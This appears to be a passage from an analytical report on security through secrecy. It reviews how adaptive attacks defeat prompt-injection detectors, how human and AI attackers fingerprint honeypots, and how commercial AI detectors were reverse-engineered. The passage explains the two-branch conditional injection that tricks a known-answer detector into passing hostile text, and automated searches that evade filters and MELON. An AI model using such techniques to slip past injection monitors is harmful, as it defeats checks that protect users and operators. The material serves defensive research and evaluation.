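In the last row, an application judges the sentiment of a text, and the attacker wants a particular judgement. The attacker can change the answer by altering the data, without injecting an instruction. The injection is then an ordinary adversarial example, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge DataSentinel isn't designed to detect. They conclude that it remains effective as long as the text contains an injected instruction.

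Their attacker knows everything except a replaceable key, which fits Kerckhoffs's principle well. But all three adaptive attacks injected the same task, sentiment analysis, and the handwritten ones covered only two of the many ways to phrase an instruction.

### Passing the check without knowing the string

Three months later, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can pass the check without knowing the string. The string and the suspect text are in the same prompt, and the method depends on the detector following any instruction in the text. The attacker can therefore write an instruction that tells the model to output the string if the prompt contains the check, and to do the attacker's task otherwise. The detector copies the string from its own prompt, so the text passes. The application's model never receives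 the check, so it does the attacker's task.

Honeywords avoid this problem because nothing in the stolen password file can affect the honeychecker. In known-answer detection, the attacker never sees the secret, but their text can still affect what the model does with it.

Choudhary and colleagues write the probability that the detector misses a two-branch injection as

P(missed) = ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is the probability that the detector follows the check despite the injection, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injected instruction. For an ordinary injection, only ε₁ counts, because following the injected instruction produces some other output. With two branches, both lead to the string.

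Suppose a detector follows the check 30% of the time, the injected instruction 60% of the time, and neither in the remaining 10%. It misses 30% of ordinary injections and 90% of two-branch injections. If training makes the detector more vulnerable to injection, so that it follows the check 1% of the time and the injected instruction 98% of the time, it misses only 1% of ordinary injections but 99% of two-branch ones.

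To test this explanation, they ran DataSentinel's detector with 500 different random strings. The injected instruction told the detector to add a particular word after the string, which would show that it was following the injection and not the check. The detector produced both the string and the word 94.8% of the time.

They then tested complete attacks, with 600 injected texts for each injected task. The table gives the share of these texts that DataSentinel detected and the attack's score when the application used Claude 4 Sonnet, one of four models they tried. The score measures how well the application did the attacker's task, and a detected text scores zero.

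| Injected task | Detected | Score with detector | Score without detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection | 1.3% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Grammar correction | 2.5% | 50.3% | 51.7% |
| Spam detection | 5.0% | 84.3% | 89.0% |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.3% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| Duplicate sentence detection | 11.8% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| Logical inference between sentences | 12.7% | 74.2% | 85.3% |
| Summarisation | 53.5% | 14.4% | 35.8% |

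The detector made little difference except on summarisation, the task it was trained on. On sentiment analysis, the attack's score was only about seven points lower than when Claude received the task directly. The attack did not need the models' weights or an automated search.

One of the handwritten attacks in the DataSentinel paper also used a conditional instruction, and the detector caught it every time. Choudhary and colleagues worded theirs differently and left out the ordinary text that normally comes before an injection. These small differences are apparently why their attack almost always succeeded.

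Choudhary and colleagues also claim that training made DataSentinel's detector worse than the model it started from. The untrained model missed 4.5–11.7% of the two-branch injections, while the trained detector missed 46.5–98.7%. But in the same tests, the untrained model caught most attacks by flagging nearly everything, including 79–100% of clean texts, while the trained detector flagged at most 1% of clean texts. The comparison supports the explanation of the flaw, but the untrained model would be useless in practice.

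### Attempts to repair the check

Choudhary and colleagues doubt that training the detector on more tasks and on two-branch injections would fix it, although the better result on summarisation suggests this repair. They argue that attackers can phrase the same instruction in a practically unlimited number of ways, and that the training would have conflicting aims, because the detector must follow injected instructions in general but not those that lead it to output the string.

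The defender could also hide the wording of the check. However, the check has a fixed answer, while the answer to the application's real task depends on the text. The attacker could write an instruction that exploits this difference without knowing the wording. Choudhary and colleagues expect this to become easier as models get better at following instructions, but they did not test an attacker who did not know the wording.

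A third repair would run the check on every possible section of the text, to try to separate the attacker's task from the conditional instruction around it. But the number of sections grows quickly with the length of the text, and the attacker can rewrite the instruction so that the check flags no single section.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a detector should not have to follow injected instructions. They suggest examining how the model produces its answer, for example which parts of the prompt it attends to. *PIShield* (2025) similarly uses a model's internal features to detect injections. Attackers have learned to imitate normal activations in image classifiers, so such a detector would need its own adaptive tests.

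### Six detectors among twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, and six are detectors.

Four of the detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs an agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a hidden request to summarise the data that the agent's tools returned. If the agent repeats an action in the second run, the action probably came from an instruction in the data, since the user's request was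 absent.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack that repeatedly propose a text, score the result and use the score to improve the next attempt. The gradient-based attack was the least reliable, and they used it on only one defence, which was not a detector. Against DataSentinel, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case and had access to the defended system's output.

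They attacked the other five detectors with an automated search in which a language model rewrote the most promising texts. When the target was a filter, the search also received the filter's confidence score and verdict. Finally, they held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants could watch the agent's actions as they tried new texts.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks on the detectors.

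| Detector | What it looks for | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Text resembling known attacks | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Text resembling known attacks | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Unsafe text (details unpublished) | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Text resembling known attacks | 71% |
| DataSentinel | A missing random string | Evaded every time, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
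| MELON | Actions repeated without the user's request | 76% uninformed, 95% informed |

Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. DataSentinel's designers, for instance, reported almost no misses, even against most of their adaptive attacks. The other defences did no better than the detectors. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, which the new search raised to 96%.

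The result for DataSentinel also weakens its designers' claim that it catches any injected instruction. Nasr and colleagues used sentiment analysis and spam detection as the two tasks, so the target and injected tasks differed. The successful texts contained instructions, but these redefined the assigned task instead of openly replacing it. Many of the texts that evaded the filters also looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would flag many more harmless messages.

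### What knowing about MELON added

The MELON experiment directly compares attackers who know about a defence with attackers who don't. Without details of MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time, because some of the texts it tried happened to trigger the attacker's action only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full details of MELON's paper and code, it quickly found a two-branch instruction much like the one that defeated DataSentinel. The success rate rose to 95%, so hiding the design had stopped about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

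This uninformed attacker was much stronger than those in most of the earlier experiments. Its search could try many texts and keep those that worked, so it could adapt to MELON's behaviour without a description of its design. An attacker who copies one injection from an old collection cannot adapt this way. Comparing the two would show how much of MELON's original protection came from attackers not knowing its design and how much from their not having a good search.

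People did at least as well as the automated search. Together, participants in the competition beat every challenge, and they produced 69 successful injections against MELON. The search succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of the challenges. A challenge counted as beaten if any one participant succeeded, so these results don't show how well a typical participant would do.

### Detection as one layer

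Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to add and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that a detector can complement a model that partly resists injection. DataSentinel took 1.6 seconds to check a text, while the application's model took 15.3 seconds to process it, so the check adds about 10% to the processing time. A smaller detector took 0.7 seconds and had similar error rates. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which seems to come from the developers of a detection tool, says that additional checks can catch attacks that the main detector misses but add some delay.

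Combining a vulnerable detector with a resistant application model makes sense in principle. A two-branch injection passes DataSentinel because the detector follows it, but the application's model must follow it too, and a model trained to ignore injected instructions might not. Liu and colleagues give some related evidence from an experiment that used the same resistant model as both detector and application. With StruQ, one such model, 99% of the injected texts passed the check, but only 5% of those made the application complete the attacker's task. The attacks still lowered the application's accuracy on its own task from 65% to 45%.

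However, Nasr and colleagues later redirected StruQ in every case they tried. They tested most defences separately, so their results don't show how well StruQ and DataSentinel would work together. But when they combined several filters, their attacks still got past all of them. Multiplying the miss rates of two layers would be misleading, because an attacker can search for text that passes both.

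The argument that detectors increase the resources an attack needs is harder to assess. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not try to measure the resources needed. An attacker who needs 160 attempts against a live email assistant may set off many alarms, and a real system need not reveal its confidence score. But attackers can do much of the work in private if they can get a copy of the detector, such as PromptGuard, which Meta has released.

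The argument about attacker effort is even weaker for known-answer detection. The two-branch injection required no search, and Choudhary and colleagues have published their code, so later attackers can start from a working example. The defender can still use a new random string for every text, but has to change the check itself.

False alarms also limit where a company can use these detectors. PromptGuard wrongly flagged at least 60% of clean texts for every task in Liu and colleagues' tests. DataSentinel raised far fewer false alarms, but its designers warn that it may flag harmless instructions, such as those a chatbot user includes with a document to explain how to process it.

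Another type of defence limits what an injected instruction can do even if the model follows it. Choudhary and colleagues describe these system-level defences as controlling which data and actions the model's output can affect. The restrictions can make an application less useful, but they do not depend on a hidden string or on the attacker's ignorance of a check.

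## Decoy machines and attackers who have been told about them

Nasr and colleagues measured how much an automated attacker gained from reading a description of MELON. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with decoy machines, and the effect seems to depend on what the attacker is told. In one experiment, professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and find weaknesses, were told only that the network might contain deception, and this warning seemed to help the defender. In a later experiment, AI agents were told how to recognise particular decoys, which helped them a great deal.

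### Honeypots and their fingerprints

A honeypot is a monitored decoy that imitates a real machine. Someone who has broken into a company's network usually scans it for other machines to attack, and may set off an alarm by connecting to the honeypot. Honeypots also waste the attacker's time and let the defender study the attacker's methods.

Simple honeypots only answer scans and accept connections, while more elaborate ones imitate a command line or an industrial controller. A complete working system would be more convincing, but an intruder could take it over and use it to attack others. *SoK* (Bridges and Mitchell, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, calls this conflict between realism and risk a long-standing paradox. Some designers now hope to ease the conflict by having a language model write the honeypot's responses.

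Any difference between a honeypot and the system it imitates can give the honeypot away. Cowrie, a free program that imitates the remote login service SSH, may accept a username that doesn't exist. Conpot, which imitates an industrial controller, has a web page supposedly last modified in 1993. Researchers call such differences fingerprints. Many organisations run the same free programs, so one published fingerprint can expose honeypots worldwide. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a 2018 search of the internet that identified 7,605 honeypots with a single packet each. The owners of 27% had not updated the software in the previous 31 months, so fixing a fingerprint in a new version may do little for the honeypots already in use.

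### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study tested decoys on more than 130 professional penetration testers. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far the participants got.

Each participant worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the network also contained 50 decoys. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to log in to or break into one failed. They were simpler than many commercial decoys, which let an intruder appear to succeed.

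The researchers told participants to act as a hacking group that already had access to the network and wanted to learn about valuable targets. They also told one of the two groups with decoys, and one of the two without, that "there may be deception on the network." They excluded 16 people, nearly all because of problems with two sessions, and analysed the other 123.

Participants had no fixed goal, so the researchers measured progress from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings and written reports. One measure was the use of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing that would work on several of the real machines.

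| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| EternalBlue attempts on real machines (average) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Successful attacks reported (average) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Valuable files copied (group total) | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |
| Participants who copied such files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

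Participants who faced decoys made significantly fewer EternalBlue attempts on real machines and reported significantly fewer successes. The difference in copied files was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

The decoys also worked well as an alarm. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, whether or not the instructions had mentioned deception. Of the commands that contained a machine's address, 52% contained a decoy's. Half of the machines were decoys, so participants chose them about as often as they would have by chance.

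### What the warning changed

The group that faced decoys and had the warning made the slowest progress, averaging 0.87 EternalBlue attempts, significantly fewer than the 3.87 of the group with neither. Decoys would slow an attacker somewhat just by doubling the number of targets. If participants had made the same number of attempts but spread them evenly over 100 machines, attempts on real machines would have fallen from 3.87 to about 1.9. The group that faced decoys without the warning stayed above that figure, while the group with both fell well below it, so the warning may have had a separate effect.

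The next table compares the two groups that faced decoys. All the differences are statistically significant.

| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys chosen as targets in a standard attack program (average) | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Minutes until the first decoy alert (average) | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Alerts for scanning several decoys (average) | 412 | 543 |
| Alerts for repeated contact with one decoy (average) | 892 | 711 |
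| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Warned participants seem to have looked for the deception, scanning widely and soon setting off an alarm. They then made fewer determined attacks on individual decoys than unwarned participants did. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as slower progress. The warning could also have made participants wary of logging in to decoys, but the researchers found no sign of avoidance, because both groups kept triggering alerts all day. They count both more scanning and fewer logins as good for the defender, and it is hard to think of a change in behaviour that they would have counted as a drawback of the warning.

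The proposed explanation is that attackers who expect decoys also become suspicious of real machines. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." Attacks often fail on real machines because of a faulty tool or an unexpected setting. Someone who expects deception may take such a failure as a sign of a decoy and give up on a machine that a second attempt would have broken into.

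Participants who faced decoys without a warning seem to have blamed themselves or their tools and tried again. Their screens showed 3,015 EternalBlue failure messages, compared with 1,098 in the warned group, although this difference was not statistically significant. The warning may have kept some participants from repeating hopeless attacks on decoys, even if it also made them doubt real machines.

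On a network without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, and the number of EternalBlue attempts hardly changed. Some participants there blamed imaginary traps, and one reported that the network was "filled with deception". Cordeiro and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that merely informing attackers slows them down. The warned participants on this network reported fewer successes and copied fewer files, however, so the study may have been too small to detect an effect. The researchers who ran the study also suspect that their simulated network was too tidy, without the careless users and odd settings that an attacker might mistake for traps.

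The vagueness of the warning may also have mattered. In an earlier pilot study, telling participants specifically to expect decoys made them start more slowly. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect decoys to work less well if attackers learn which product the defender uses, where the decoys are and how each one is set up, but they did not test this.

The participants had one day, but more than half said that their usual assignments last at least a week, which would give them more time to learn to tell decoys from real machines. They also worked alone, couldn't bring proprietary tools and faced no punishment if the defender noticed them. The paper tests many measures and leaves out comparisons that were not significant. It gives good evidence that decoys can still work when attackers have been given a vague warning, and weaker evidence that the warning makes decoys more effective.

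### AI agents with a list of fingerprints

Cordeiro and colleagues gave AI attackers much more specific information. Their system, Rouxii, uses a language model to choose which tests to run on a network and to interpret the results. They tested it with three open models on eleven arrangements of real services and honeypots, and repeated the whole experiment twelve times. The honeypots were Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot, which imitates a fuel tank gauge.

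The agents had to label each service as a honeypot, real or absent. One group saw only the test results. The other also received a list of fingerprints for these three honeypots, a note whenever a result matched a fingerprint, and rules for deciding when a match meant the service was a honeypot. Both groups used the same models and tests. The experiment produced 1,544 reports, 792 from these two groups and the rest from two existing attack programs.

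The table gives the share of honeypot services that the agents identified correctly. Conpot counts as three services.

| Imitated service | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login (Cowrie) | 68% | 98% |
| Web page (Conpot) | 38% | over 99% |
| S7 industrial protocol (Conpot) | 2% | over 99% |
| Modbus industrial protocol (Conpot) | 0% | 90% |
| Fuel tank gauge (GasPot) | 2% | 99% |
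| All | 19% | 97% |

The agents with the list wrongly flagged a real login service in one of 142 cases (0.7%), compared with seven of 142 (4.9%) for the others, so their improvement did not come from labelling everything a honeypot. But the login service was the only real service in the experiment. Every industrial service and fuel gauge was a honeypot, so an agent could have scored perfectly on them by assuming that all such services are fake. It is unknown how often the list would mislead an agent about a real industrial controller.

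Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limited the agents without the list, since both groups saw almost the same traces. But those agents seem to have lacked knowledge, because a product name means little to someone who doesn't know that a particular honeypot always gives it. The list supplied that knowledge and nearly gave away the answer, because the researchers had written it to cover the honeypots they were testing. The 97% figure shows that models can apply such a list reliably, but not how they would do against a honeypot missing from it.

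For familiar services, a model may not need the list, so a defender can't assume that a decoy will fool an attacker who doesn't have it. Gemma 4, one of the three models, identified Cowrie in all 48 cases without the list and never flagged the real login service. In one case it detected that the machine accepted several nonsensical usernames. All three models did much worse on industrial protocols, probably because their training data contains less about these protocols.

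The two existing attack programs identified 11% and 16% of the honeypots they faced. The first, PentestGPT, reached a verdict on only 38% of them, often because it kept sending messages that the honeypot didn't answer. With one model, its runs took nearly two and a half hours on average, while Rouxii without the list took about five minutes. The honeypots slowed PentestGPT, but so did its lack of tools for industrial protocols, and real controllers might have slowed it too.

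Cordeiro and colleagues also found that an attacker who recognises a decoy can sometimes turn it against its owner.

### Knowing that decoys exist and recognising them

The agents without the list already knew that honeypots were possible, because "honeypot" was one of the answers they could give. The jump from 19% to 97% therefore measures the benefit of knowing how to recognise one. The Tularosa warning did not tell participants how to recognise a decoy.

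Suppose half of the machines on a network are decoys. An attacker who knows this still has no reason to prefer one machine to another. Suppose also that an attack always fails on a decoy and fails 80% of the time on a real machine. After a failure, the chance that the machine is a decoy is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56

so the attacker has learned very little. A fingerprint test that flags 97% of decoys and 0.7% of real machines is far more informative.

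| What the attacker knows about a machine | Chance that it is a decoy |
|---|---|
| Half of all machines are decoys | 50% |
| An attack on it failed | 56% |
| The fingerprint test flagged it | 99% |
| The fingerprint test did not flag it | 3% |

In the first two cases, the attacker has to risk an alarm or leave real machines alone. With the fingerprint test, the attacker can usually avoid the decoys and concentrate on the rest.

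By Kerckhoffs's standard, a defender should be able to admit that a network contains decoys and hide only which machines they are, much as honeywords hide only which password is real. The defender can replace this secret by moving the decoys to new addresses. Moving them doesn't help against a fingerprint, a difference in how decoys answer that lets an attacker recognize them at any address. The defender then has to change the software, which protects the decoys only until someone finds another difference.

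In one test, Cordeiro and colleagues gave agents a warning similar to the Tularosa one. After each scan, they asked the agent for its next step, then told it that some of the services were honeypots and asked again. Agents without the list dropped 23% of the targets they had planned to attack, and agents with it dropped 40%. These figures combine honeypots and real services, so they don't show whether a vague warning makes AI agents avoid real machines.

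The two studies also used different decoys, and one measured progress through a network while the other measured correct labels. Nobody has yet given human testers a list of fingerprints for the decoys they faced and compared their progress with that of testers who had only a warning.

### Acting on suspicion

An attacker can make use of a fingerprint without being certain. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, designed an AI attacker with a limited budget for running its language model. Before breaking in anywhere, it gives each machine a score

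b · V − (1 − b) · P

where b measures from 0 to 1 how genuine the machine looks, V is the severity of its weakness, and P is a penalty for entering a honeypot, set at 0.438. The attacker rejects any machine with b below 0.5. A machine with a severe weakness (V = 0.9) that looks only slightly more real than false (b = 0.55) scores 0.30. One with a milder weakness (V = 0.6) that looks almost certainly real (b = 0.95) scores 0.55, so the attacker tries it first. The attacker also lowers the score of machines on which it has already spent a lot.

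After breaking into a machine, the attacker checks whether it can send data out. Owners often block outgoing connections from a honeypot so that intruders can't use it against others, but the block can also reveal that the machine is a honeypot. Xie and colleagues set up a network of 12 real machines and eight honeypots so that every real machine could send data to the attacker's collection point and no honeypot could. They report that their attacker used its budget effectively there. The check would be less reliable on a network that also restricts its real servers.

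Defenders can also take advantage of an attacker's caution. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues mention "fake honeypots", which are real systems made to look like decoys to deter attackers. An agent that rejects any machine with a known honeypot fingerprint might leave such a system alone. This would probably stop working once attackers learned of it, since they could no longer rely on the fingerprint's presence or absence to judge whether a machine was real.

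An attacker that recognises a trap may still fall for it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents kept acting on false evidence even after they had named the trap. It also cites AgentSnare, which leads agents to a decoy machine simulated by a language model. In three attempts at each of 15 test tasks, no agent exploited the real target. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), AgentSnare chooses its fake files and services during the attack, based on what the agent has done so far. A fixed list of fingerprints might be less useful against decoys that vary like this.

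### Decoys that attackers ignore or normal users touch

In *Perry* (2025), an AI attacker that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials on a network without decoys. It stole none in 30 trials with decoys, ten for each of three layouts. Two successes are too few to show how much the decoys reduced theft, but about 90% of the attacker's commands went to the decoys.

Decoys can also fail against an attacker who suspects nothing. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) placed a false backup file and a false internal service beside a real weakness, a debugging page that revealed a working access key. In two test runs, a small AI agent read the real key and copied the protected records in six requests. It never touched a decoy because the key was enough to reach the records.

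Ghifiardi then put the bait where the weakness had been. An even smaller model, given instructions on where to look, tried to copy the records in 20 trials for each version of the service.

| Debugging page | Records copied | Attacker detected and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a false key that triggers an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

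Removing the weakness was enough to stop the theft, and the decoy added only detection. Many decoy experiments don't test removing the weakness without adding a decoy, so they can't separate the two effects. This experiment tested only one artificial service, and larger models might behave differently.

In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an AI agent doing legitimate work had the correct key in its instructions. It looked at the debugging page anyway, used the false key and lost its access. A legitimate agent in a later run saw the same bait and left it alone. Decoys may therefore raise more false alarms on networks where AI agents do routine work. Ghifiardi recommends that defenders treat the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and temporarily block only the user involved.

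## Commercial detectors whose workings became known

Anyone can download Cowrie or Conpot and look for differences from the systems they imitate. Companies that sell detectors usually keep the code and the trained model private, and outsiders see at most a verdict or a score. Between 2019 and 2021, outsiders learned part of how three such detectors worked: a malware detector from Cylance, an email filter from Proofpoint and an image-matching system from Apple. We can't judge from these cases how long such secrets usually last, because nobody reports the ones that remain secret.

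### Cylance's malware detector

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that scores each program file from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (harmless). A neural network calculates the score from about 7,000 features, such as the file's timestamp and the text it contains. Cylance encrypted the network and deliberately made the surrounding code hard to read.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers at a Sydney security firm got around this. Patents and public talks had already revealed parts of the design, and the program's detailed log recorded each file's score. The program also had to decrypt the network to use it, so every customer received the decryption key. The researchers didn't need the key at first, because they could run the scoring component on their own files. Anyone can buy an antivirus program, so attackers can obtain one more easily than they could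 the cipher machines that worried Kerckhoffs.

The researchers found that Cylance had added a list of exceptions, a few dozen families of programs for which the system could override the network's score. Making malware resemble one of these programs looked too hard, since the comparison used thousands of features. But the list included a popular online game, and the researchers guessed that Cylance had later retrained the network to accept it, which might have biased the network towards treating files with text from the game as harmless. When they added such text to a password-stealing tool, its score rose from −852 to 999.

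The researchers say they are not AI experts. One of them, Adi Ashkenazy, said the analysis, bypass and blog post took about a week in all, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They published on 18 July 2019 without warning the company, because they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability.

Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal and affected only one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. However, Skylight Cyber had run altered files on machines protected by Cylance, and no other component had stopped them. The company added checks for tampering, changed the network to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

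In September, BlackBerry Cylance reported that, at its request, the independent testing organisation SE Labs had tried the original technique and others on the repaired product. The table compares the published results.

| Test | Source of the figure | Malicious files that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common malware programs of May 2019 | Skylight Cyber | 100% |
| 384 malicious files | Skylight Cyber | 88.5% |
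| The company's internal tests | Cylance | 50% |
| Altered files after the repair | SE Labs | 0% |

The last result shows that the repair worked against the attacks SE Labs tried. The company's summary omits the number of files and whether the testers studied the repaired network from the inside as Skylight Cyber had.

In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the patch to stop the text that Skylight Cyber had used from working and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for manipulation. It based this judgement on attacks against image classifiers, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits such attacks.

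The patch reached connected customers automatically, so the company could replace its secret quickly. But each replacement also goes to every customer, so another team of researchers can reverse-engineer it in the same way. Ashkenazy thought that correcting the bias properly would require new features and a retrained network.

### Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint's detector was harder to take apart because someone who sends an email does not receive a copy of the recipient's filter. But the filter wrote its scores into each message's headers, lines of technical information that most email programs hide. Customers used these scores to see how the filter had judged a message. If a message went to an address that did not exist, another mail server might return it to the sender with the scores still attached.

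Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that used collected scores to train a copy of the filter's model. They presented it at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September 2019, according to the programme entry *42* (DerbyCon, 2019). An attacker can use such a copy as a substitute model to learn in private what makes a message score well.

A detector is easier to copy if it shows numerical scores instead of only verdicts. A verdict of "spam" or "not spam" carries at most one bit of information, while a score with 1,000 possible values can carry almost ten. An attacker who sees scores can learn much more from each message, and can tell whether a small change helped even when the verdict stays the same.

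AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that the live system did not detect. There appears to be no published success rate and no record of how long the copying took.

The official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, appeared on 30 March 2020, almost seven months after the talk. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem 3.7 out of 10, or low. That rating counts the leaked scores as a small loss of confidential information and counts no loss of integrity. It leaves out the harm that a malicious email might do once it arrived.

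Proofpoint gave several reasons for the low rating. The copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the model behind it did not look for viruses or malware. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a second, newer engine, which adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time.

The newer engine resembles a key that changes often and differs between users. A copy built from one recipient's scores could soon be out of date, and might be wrong for another recipient from the start. But Proofpoint reported no test of how well a copied model worked against the newer engine. Frequent updates also don't help if the same wording still gets a good score afterwards, because the old copy remains useful to the attacker.

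Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for nonexistent addresses before it reached other servers. The company said customers could also stop adding the scores to messages without making the product less effective, so their filters had been revealing the scores unnecessarily.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known child sexual abuse material in photographs that people uploaded to iCloud. The system used NeuralHash, a perceptual hash, which should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. According to Apple's security review, the phone would compare each photograph's hash with an encrypted database of hashes of known illegal images. Apple would be able to examine the matches only after an account exceeded a certain number of them.

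A version of NeuralHash was already on people's phones in iOS 14.3, an earlier release of the iPhone's operating system. A developer called AsuharietYgvar found it and rebuilt it to run on an ordinary computer. In an announcement that iHorseHead copied to a MacRumors forum, the developer explained that Apple had hidden the code under obfuscated names. The concealment seems to have worked while outsiders had no reason to look for the code, but it lasted about two weeks after Apple's announcement.

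*NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) dates the developer's publication to Wednesday 18 August, while OSNews dates it to Tuesday. Within hours, someone (Cory Cornelius, according to OSNews) had produced a collision, two different images with the same hash. Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reported the collision on 18 August and predicted that people would next try to make innocent images that the system would mistake for illegal ones.

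According to Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, Apple had claimed a false match rate of 3 in 100 million and assumed a more cautious 1 in a million. At the cautious rate, someone with 10,000 photographs would have about a 1% chance of at least one false match. But these rates describe ordinary photographs and do not limit how many false matches a person can create on purpose.

Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reports that Apple did not intend to use that version. A newer one might have been harder to fool, but it would also have had to run on the phone, where people could extract it.

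### Apple's second, undisclosed hash

The blog Educated Guesswork lists three safeguards Apple had against forged NeuralHash matches: the secret database, a second perceptual hash on Apple's servers, and human reviewers. Because the database is secret, an attacker can't easily tell which hashes to imitate. However, anyone who has the NeuralHash program and an illegal image from the database can compute that image's hash without breaking the encryption.

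To deal with this attacker, Apple planned to apply the second hash, before any human review, to pictures that had already matched under NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork quotes Apple as saying that it chose this hash to reject harmless images "that were adversarially perturbed to cause false NeuralHash matches". A forged picture would have to match under both hashes to reach a reviewer, and Apple did not plan to disclose the second algorithm.

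This secret is hard for attackers to extract. The second hash runs only on Apple's servers, so nobody can find it in a phone. An attacker would also learn little from queries, because the check begins only after an account passes the threshold, and the user does not see the result. An attacker might learn something from whether Apple closed the account, but each attempt would put an account at risk.

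Replacing the server's perceptual hash would be harder. Apple could change the software on its servers without updating any phones, but someone with lawful access to the images in the database would have to compute a new hash of every one. A perceptual hash also has to be designed rather than simply drawn at random. If Apple chose among a few well-known designs, an attacker could prepare a picture that matches under all of them. A newly trained network would offer more possible choices, although pictures forged for another hash might still match under it.

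The second hash checks only images that NeuralHash has already matched, so it can reject a false match but cannot catch an illegal image that someone has altered to avoid a NeuralHash match. Requiring both hashes to match reduces false alarms, but it cannot reduce the number of missed images and may increase it. The secret would mainly have protected innocent users and spared the reviewers work. If it had leaked, the reviewers could still have recognised a harmless picture. Apple later dropped the plan, so nobody has measured how well the complete system would have worked.

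### What recorded attackers do

Security researchers found all three weaknesses, and real attackers may have less skill or patience. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that research on adversarial examples gives a misleading picture of actual attacks. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

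Apruzzese and colleagues also examined fake login pages that a security company's detector could not classify confidently. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. Most of the 100 relied on simple changes to a company's name or logo, of a kind phishers have used for decades. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove how any particular page was made.

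The sample is also limited to pages that made the detector uncertain, while many attacks in the research literature aim for a confident wrong answer. A page that achieved this would have passed without reaching an analyst. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but it could easily have missed more sophisticated attacks.

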